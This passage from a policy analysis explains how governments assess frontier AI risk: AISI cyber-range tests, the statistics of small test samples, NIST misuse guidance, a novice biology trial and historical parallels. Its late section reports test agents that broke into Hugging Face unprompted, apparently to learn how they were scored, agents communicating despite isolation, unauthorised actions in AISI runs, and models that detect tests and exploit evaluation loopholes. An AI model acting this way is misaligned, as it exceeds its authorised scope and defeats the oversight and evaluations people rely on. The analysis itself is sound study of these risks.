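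The 2023 register mostly avoided the problem by treating AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years, and describing it briefly without a score. Chronic risks now have their own publication, the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, while the register remains the government's principal assessment of acute risks, which arrive as sudden emergencies.

Frontier AI is hard to classify as either a chronic risk or an emergency. A gradual loss of trust in news is a chronic risk, but an AI agent that shuts down a hospital's computers is an emergency. The register already had entries for cyberattacks on essential services, and officials could treat AI as something that makes those attacks more likely. Departments with existing plans would then know what to do, but AI would appear as a contributing factor in several departments' risks, and nobody would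 be responsible for examining the AI models themselves.

### Threat models and NIST's guidance on misuse

In threat modelling, officials start with the outcome described in a reasonable worst case and work backwards to the people who might cause it. They specify an attacker's goals, skills and money, and the stages the attacker would have to get through. Then they ask which stages an AI model would help with. They draw on intelligence reports, past criminal cases and specialists in the field to produce a short list of model abilities worth testing.

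How officials define the risk depends on the attacker they have in mind. A model that explains basic laboratory work could help an amateur a lot but adds nothing for a state weapons programme. Officials who think mainly about states will therefore call the model harmless, while those who think mainly about amateurs may call it dangerous, even though most amateurs would fail at a later stage where the model doesn't help.

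In the United States, NIST published a first draft of guidance for companies, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in July 2024. The draft covered deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example by developing a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. NIST asked developers to draw up threat profiles of likely attackers and to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before training it, by comparing it with existing models. It also asked them to protect the model from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only when they had that risk under control. Because NIST defined the problem as misuse, the draft did not cover accidents, discrimination or systems that act against their makers' wishes.

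In its guidance, NIST asked each developer to decide how much misuse risk was unacceptable. It did not set a number itself, which was understandable for a measurement agency with no power to regulate. But two careful companies could follow the guidance, choose different levels and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

When NIST invited public comments, some of the objections concerned what a threshold should measure. Supporters of openly released models argued that officials should count only marginal risk, which is what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, so an answer that anyone can find with a search engine should not count against it. NIST largely accepted this argument and put more emphasis on marginal risk in its second draft, in January 2025. The draft also added material on open models and separate appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological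 misuse. It still let developers decide how much risk was acceptable.

Marginal risk is the right idea for judging a single release, but its baseline shifts with each new model. If each model is only slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising. Preventing this would require fixing the baseline at a particular date, which NIST did not do. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the work within days of the second draft.

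### What an evaluation measures

In October 2023, the UK government called the safety testing of frontier AI "ad-hoc". AISI has since built a large set of tests. Its cyber evaluations are the easiest to trace from experiment to advice.

An evaluation needs a task, a way to score it and usually a comparison with people. This comparison is less objective than it sounds, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert. For its written questions in chemistry and biology, AISI used people with PhDs or equivalent experience, which could include four years in biosecurity policy. These experts scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology, so a minister who hears that a model has "passed expert level" might wrongly imagine a test that experts find easy. AISI noted that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory, so it also tests practical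 skills such as planning experiments.

AISI runs two kinds of cyber tests. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. To test longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out many steps in the right order.

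One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

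The choice of score affects how big this result looks. The new model got only somewhat further than the old one if we count steps, but it was the first to complete an attack. Neither score is obviously right, because a criminal might get what he wants after 15 steps, and a competent defender might notice him after five.

AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might do better. On the other hand, the range was an easy target. It had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say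 for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had not finished Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so AISI had declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

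### What ten attempts can tell a minister

Ten attempts are not many. If a model's true success rate on the range were 30 percent, it could easily finish one attempt in ten or five in ten by luck. A Wilson interval is a standard way of showing how much luck could matter. If *p* is the proportion of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, then:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

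half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the April result, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10. The centre is about 0.36 and the half-width about 0.25, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 successes in 10, the centre is 0.57 and the half-width 0.26, so the interval runs from about 31 to 83 percent.

The two intervals overlap a great deal. These runs do not establish that the model's success rate rose, so they would not support telling a minister that it doubled in a month. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The newer version is probably better, because it also completed a range that the older one had failed to complete, but the increase from 3 to 6 would be weak evidence by itself.

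An official can tell the minister, without any statistics, that a model has completed the simulated attack, since one success proves it is possible. The official can also say that no earlier model had managed it in AISI's tests. But giving the success rate as "about 30 percent" would suggest more precision than the tests support, and "somewhere between one in ten and six in ten" is closer to what AISI learned.

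The interval accounts only for chance, and it assumes that the attempts were independent and made under the same conditions. It does not account for the difference between AISI's test range and a real company's network, which is probably the larger uncertainty and which no formula can calculate. In April, a minister could have told Parliament something like "A new model has carried out a full simulated attack on a small, poorly defended network in three of ten attempts, starting from inside, and we do not know how it would do against an organisation that actively defends itself," without having to correct the record later.

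Governments can also publish the uncertainty in their test results. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, and a chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows 95 percent confidence intervals. AISI published the number of successes in its April and May range tests, along with charts showing the spread between the best and worst runs.

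### How AISI changed its estimate of the trend

A minister will also want to know how fast AI capabilities are advancing. AISI measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Length is how long the task takes a human expert, and AISI sets the reliability at 80 percent. It uses its narrow tasks because it has too few ranges to show a trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

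In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Over two years, the tasks would get 8 times longer at the first rate and about 34 times longer at the second.

The February estimate was internal. By the time AISI described it in the May post, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

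The tasks were also becoming too easy for the newest models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks cannot show how far its ability extends. AISI kept the measure usable by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fraction of what it allowed on the ranges. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

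The human timings are also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it had only a few timings for the six longest. To check whether any one model was responsible for the February trend, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results on software tasks from METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. These checks are good evidence that progress was fast, with doubling measured in months, but they give little support to any precise future date. AISI made clear that its curve was not a prediction.

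AISI changed its estimate substantially in three months, and within another three months two models had overtaken the new estimate. Both surprises were in the same direction. This history is perhaps the most useful thing for a minister to know, and an official who briefs only the latest number leaves it out.

### The briefing note

A briefing note condenses all of this into a page or two, with a recommendation and perhaps some options. The official who writes it decides which caveats go in the first paragraph and which go in an annex the minister may not open. Some caveats disappear later. For example, the 2023 papers carried disclaimers, but in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers called the papers "our assessment" and credited them with laying the groundwork for an international agreement.

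Officials also have to put uncertain findings into words. British intelligence analysts use a common scale on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* uses the phrase for its judgement that regulation was failing to anticipate future developments. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, uses it for the judgement that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient. A shared scale prevents readers from interpreting the same word differently, but it can also make a group's informed opinion look like a calculated probability.

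The most recent case shows the whole path from a test to public advice. After April, AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and says the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

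The small number of runs matters less when the result is this lopsided. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is about 76 to 100 percent, well above the April result even though the target was harder. The remaining doubts are about the test itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones, and that no security team was there to respond. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's promise to correct the error in future versions.

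AISI nonetheless called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable claim about the models' underlying ability, since better tools or a bigger budget would probably improve the results, but it would be wrong about the danger to a well-run company, which has people watching its network. AISI also wrote that there was no evidence the acceleration would slow down. That is true, but it is closer to a forecast than anything in the May post, and a short list of impressive results is not evidence that the acceleration will continue either.

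The NCSC turned the result into advice on the same day. Its headline message, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), was that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Peter Haigh, the deputy chief technology officer who wrote it, was more careful in the text. He warned readers not to take the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, according to Help Net Security. That second judgement goes beyond what AISI tested because Haigh, as an adviser should, combined the result with what the NCSC knows about how badly many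 organisations protect themselves. However, "perhaps likely" is not a term on the intelligence scale, and a reader could take it to mean anything from a real possibility to a strong expectation.

Haigh recommended that organisations fix known flaws within hours, take unnecessary systems off the internet, watch for intruders, and review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. He acknowledged that the security measures were not new and that only the urgency had changed. The advice is fairly safe to give on uncertain evidence, because fixing flaws quickly is worth doing whether a model's attacks on real networks succeed 5 percent of the time or 50 percent. A decision to delay a model's release, or to make government testing compulsory, depends much more on the success rate and on how high someone thinks it must be to justify that decision.

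In December, Britain still had no public threshold to compare the result with. Constantin reported that AISI, the government body that tested the models, said its results supported OpenAI's view that both had reached "Critical", a level of cyber ability that OpenAI had defined.

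## What can be known about harms that have no precedent?

AISI could check whether a model could break into a simulated network, but ministers also ask about harms that have never happened, such as a biological attack by an amateur who made the weapon with a chatbot's help, or an AI system that its developer cannot stop. The lack of cases is some evidence that these harms are rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many chances they have had to happen and whether future chances will resemble past ones.

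### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished two situations that people usually call by the same name. He used "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. An insurer, for example, knows roughly how many houses in ten thousand will burn down, though not which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can assemble such a group, generally because the situation is too unusual.

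A flood on a coast with a century of tide records is close to what Knight meant by risk. A first catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be what he called uncertainty, because there are no earlier ones to count. Officials can instead estimate its probability from a group of other cases, such as all software failures or all technologies with both civilian and military uses. Each group gives a different rate, and officials cannot tell from the data which comparison is right. Knight thought that even true uncertainties become a little more regular when people group them by almost any similarity, so these estimates have some value. But a minister who sees only the final percentage won't know that officials had to choose a group to calculate it.

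Knight also noticed that people facing a single decision turn their opinions into odds and then treat them like any other odds. An expert who puts a 5 percent chance on an AI catastrophe by 2035 is doing this. The number is useful for comparing experts, but it isn't based on a count of past events, so it should also be easier to change. One surprising test result might reasonably double it, while one wet winter should barely affect a 5 percent estimate based on a century of tide records.

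Engineers usually manage risk by reducing the likelihood and severity of a harm to an acceptable level, which assumes that someone can estimate both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most AI standards that take this approach were written for narrow systems, before frontier AI existed, and that scientists have no stable consensus to replace them. Knight's list of ways to deal with uncertainty included better prediction and more control over events. Governments attempt prediction when they test AI systems. They could attempt control by limiting what developers may release, but they would have to decide when to impose those limits.

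### Acting early and acting late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why the timing is so difficult. Early in a technology's life, governments could change its course fairly cheaply, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, making it slow and expensive to change. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

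Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite this dilemma and go no further. To live with the dilemma, Collingridge proposed that societies keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and make systems less sensitive to error. A hospital that can switch between AI suppliers, or run for a day without any of them, has more ways to respond to problems, including ones its managers did not predict.

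Governments have also done better since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma is real but not disabling. Governments coped well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. They had more trouble with new ways of causing harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined.

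Frontier AI belongs in both groups. When a model breaks into a company's network, security staff can draw on what they already know about break-ins. This is why the NCSC could respond to AISI's latest results with advice that it admitted was not new. But nobody has long experience of loss of control, in which software pursues an aim its makers did not intend. Officials can therefore know much more about AI-assisted hacking than about loss of control, and they should be suspicious of any single estimate of "AI risk" that covers both.

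*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce with a secretariat drawn partly from AISI, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when governments should act. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

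This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but adds a problem with the evidence. Collingridge assumed that knowledge would arrive eventually, though too late to act on easily. With AI, developers may replace a model before researchers have finished studying it carefully. A government can also undo an unnecessary rule more easily than a failure to regulate. Parliament can repeal a reporting rule, perhaps slowly, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

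### What 300 clean tests show

Waiting for evidence makes more sense if a long period without harm is reassuring, and statisticians have a simple way to measure how reassuring it is. Suppose testers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on any one trial, and *n* the number of trials. If *p* is the same each time and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open, we set this chance at 5 percent:

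(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 trials, the upper bound is about 1 percent. The true rate could be zero, but a model with a 1 percent failure rate would still complete 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

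If people made a million similar requests a day, a failure rate of one percent, which may sound small to a minister, would mean 10,000 failures a day. To bring the upper bound on that rate down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

A clean record over very few trials is very weak evidence of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At 95 percent confidence, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Engineers had other reasons to worry, and the good record made those easier to dismiss.

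The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same thing, which is often untrue in AI testing. Suppose a developer releases six versions of a model in a year and testers try each one 50 times. They can report 300 clean trials, but only 50 of them involved the newest version, so the upper bound for that version is about 6 percent. The other 250 help only if the new version behaves like the old ones, and it may not. A clean record on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks from early 2025 would have been accurate at the time, but it would have stopped being useful within a year.

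Trials also have to be independent. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each, the 300 answers may be little more informative than 30, and the upper bound is then closer to 10 percent.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that tests resemble real use. Attackers keep looking until they find wording that works, and then they share it, so a model could refuse 299 out of 300 requests and still be unsafe. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, officials would not learn how it behaves in deployment even from 300,000 clean trials.

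More trials of the same kind cannot fix these problems. Officials need different kinds of evidence, such as tests that look like ordinary work, reports of what goes wrong after release, and experiments with people.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons illustrate why experiments with people matter. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The tests mostly measured how well the models answered questions, and did not show whether a person with no training could use the answers in a laboratory.

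*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

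Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a common research virus instead of a dangerous one. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the only laboratory training they offered was in safety. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scorers did not know which group each sample came from.

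The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

The people with language models did better on some parts of the work. About 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also reached more of the intermediate steps. Language models were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

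Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an analysis they had not planned before the trial, pooling results from all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers put the probability of at least some improvement at about 86 percent.

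A sceptical official could read this as good news. The largest public experiment of its kind found no significant benefit, even with safety classifiers off. The participants had two months in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an amateur terrorist would first have to find and stock one. The researchers had planned for about 40 percent of the language-model group to finish, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent. That would have been between 21 and 31 people, but only four finished. This is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks.

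The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Because so few people finished, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent. A cautious official might also worry more about the most capable novice than the average one. Forty percent of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and a determined attacker would probably try harder.

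Both officials would be reading the numbers correctly, but the sceptic has the better case about the models tested, and the cautious official about later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The two officials might agree to fund a larger trial with newer models, but they would still disagree about what the government should do while it waits for the results.

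### The argument over evidence-based policy

Researchers had been arguing about that question since 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. That September, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

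They wanted more research into marginal risk, more transparency from developers, and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of misuse. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability, with suitable policies. This could help people agree on how to respond to a development even if they disagree about whether it will happen.

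Others suspected that the call for evidence was a polite way to oppose the bill. Transformer observed that many of the people making it were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks. A government that may act only on demonstrated harm can do nothing about a catastrophe until one has happened.

Casper and colleagues made the most detailed reply. They accepted that evidence is indispensable but argued that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and industry pays many of them. A government that relies on this evidence will therefore neglect some problems that nobody had a reason or a way to study. They also pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which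 demanded more proof for decades to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use, while process regulation governs how they develop and deploy them, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report serious incidents. They argued that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the UK had adopted one, a government institute to study AI risks.

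Officials can sometimes choose between policies with only a rough estimate of how likely a disaster is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disaster would cost £100 billion. A reporting rule costs £10 million a year and would reduce the yearly chance of the disaster by a tenth, while a ban costs £5 billion a year and would halve it. The reporting rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of disaster is above 0.1 percent, and the ban only if it is above 10 percent. An official who believes the chance is between 0.5 and 5 percent can therefore support the rule and reject the ban.

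This calculation is weakest in its assumption about the rule's effect. A report can prevent harm only if someone reads it and has the power to respond. Casper and colleagues called the risk of imposing some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but they did not measure it. Paperwork is usually a greater burden for a small company than for a large one, and an independent assessment could delay a release. They replied to objections about burden by noting that leading developers had already promised to do several of these things voluntarily. This is a good answer for the leading developers, but it does not address how the rules would affect their smaller competitors.

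Another objection is that process rules may produce information that persuades legislators to pass substantive ones. Casper and colleagues replied that this would be evidence-based policy working as it should. I think most supporters of evidence-based policy would have to agree.

They also reported that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 paper, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the paper did not disclose. The signatories later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Policymakers should have known about these interests. The argument for a high standard of evidence still has to be judged on its merits, and several signatories had no such affiliation.

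The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that a registry of capable models might improve transparency, and registration is second on the list of 15. They differ mainly over whether governments should require such measures now or first study how to design them. Their disagreement about harmful events was abstract in 2024, since neither side could cite an AI system that had caused serious damage by acting on its own.

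### What the 2026 incidents added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its production database. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 had joined the attack, according to METR, which thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. ITPro reported that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also broke into other organisations' systems.

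AISI separately reported 19 actions that its testers had not authorised, in 10 of 122 test runs. Unlike the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, these results include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Agents took unauthorised actions in about 8 percent of runs, with a Wilson interval of about 4 to 14 percent. Counting runs is more informative here than counting actions, since one run can contain several related actions.

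A small test can easily miss a problem. If the true rate of unsanctioned actions is 8 percent, a tester who does only ten runs has a more than 40 percent chance of seeing none. But the rate does not mean that 8 percent of the agents people use at work will break into something, because it applies to AISI's tests, where an unsanctioned action can be trivial or serious.

The incidents confirmed some official warnings. The Hugging Face attack was a limited example of loss of control, which the UK government had listed as a risk in October 2023, when many people considered it speculative. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned about models exploiting loopholes in evaluations, which was even closer to what happened five months later.

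Other official definitions fitted the attack badly. NIST's draft guidance covered only deliberate misuse, and nobody had misused a model here. The threshold in President Trump's June order concerns a model's capabilities, but the surprise in July was what the agents did without instructions. The attack also happened during a test, before any decision to release the models publicly, so a government that checks models only shortly before release could miss this kind of harm.

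The incidents did not test the most serious warnings. OpenAI contained its agents once it discovered what they had done, so the attack does not show that an AI system can permanently escape human control. It also has no bearing on whether AI can help a novice make a biological weapon. In Knight's terms, officials now have only the beginnings of a group of similar cases. Companies reported most of these cases themselves, and nobody knows how many tests went well or how many breaches went unnoticed.

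People who wanted proof of harm before regulation now have it, and the harm is of the kind the 2024 blueprint was supposed to plan for. Advocates of process rules can reply that an incident-reporting law would have been more useful if it had existed before July.

Legislators responded much faster to the attack than they had to the warnings. On 23 July, ten days after the attack ended, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* that a bill in the US House of Representatives would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The bill's sponsors chose this remedy more than a month before the public had a detailed account of the cause, which came when OpenAI and METR published their investigations on 26 August. This power might be sensible anyway, but it would help only if someone noticed the problem in time, and OpenAI did not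 identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack.

Narayan said in his October speech that an attack on the UK like the one on Australia's health data portal was "likely, if not inevitable", and he told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Ministers also promised to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses, in connection with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords.

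Near misses are especially valuable when harm is rare, because officials can count them before a disaster happens. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, according to ITPro. If so, a hospital would have to report that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company that ran the agent would not have to.

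## How did officials handle earlier technologies that had no precedent?

Officials often compare AI with older technologies because there are so few AI incidents to count. Three American cases are useful because their outcomes differed. In the 1970s, biologists feared that recombinant DNA might start an epidemic, but it proved much safer than they expected. In 1998, a financial regulator asked whether private derivatives needed more oversight, and Congress stopped it from acting. In 2008, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies what they knew about nanomaterials, and most did not reply.

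### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. A year later, researchers in California found an enzyme that cut DNA so that the ends stuck together easily, and many laboratories could suddenly do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

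Scientists had little evidence about the dangers of recombinant DNA. Millions of people had received polio vaccine containing the virus SV40, and by January 1973 the available records showed no change in cancer rates. That was reassuring about the virus, but not about new combinations of genes. Donald Fredrickson explained in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the experiments scientists thought might be hazardous were also the ones that could show whether the hazard was real. He was writing partly about his own decisions, because he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

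Researchers working on recombinant DNA defined its risks themselves, before Congress had a bill to consider. In April 1974 Berg and six other scientists met for a day, and in July they asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. They also asked NIH to appoint a committee and write guidelines.

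About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Paul Berg chose the guests. They agreed that the more dangerous they guessed an experiment was, the stricter its containment should be. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a statement whose final wording nobody had seen. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped to start the moratorium on the research. The next day NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules.

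The group Science for the People had told the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. Both had a point, since the scientists who guessed at the hazards were also the ones whose experiments the rules would restrict. But few others understood the techniques well enough to propose a containment level, and the scientists chose rules that slowed their own work.

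### How NIH enforced its guidelines

Fredrickson issued the full guidelines in June 1976. Congress had not given NIH the power to regulate laboratories, but NIH could stop funding them. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to impose them on the scientists they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily.

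Losing a grant was a serious threat because the federal government paid for most of the research. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without authorisation. NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years, as the ethicist LeRoy Walters recounts in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

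NIH had less control over what happened inside a laboratory. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes a San Francisco team that cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977, using a carrier for the gene that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. After a conversation with NIH's deputy director, the head of the laboratory recommended destroying the bacteria. The team then repeated the work with a carrier that was certified but less safe than the first, and announced its success in May without mentioning the breach.

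### Why Congress did not pass a law

In March 1977 most people in the debate thought a federal law was inevitable, according to Cook-Deegan. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least 12 bills between 1976 and 1979. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until somebody had assessed the risk. S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House passed committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

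One reason is that the evidence changed while Congress was working. Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that recombinant DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a cause of epidemics. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that a bill was advancing as several people who had raised the alarm were changing their minds.

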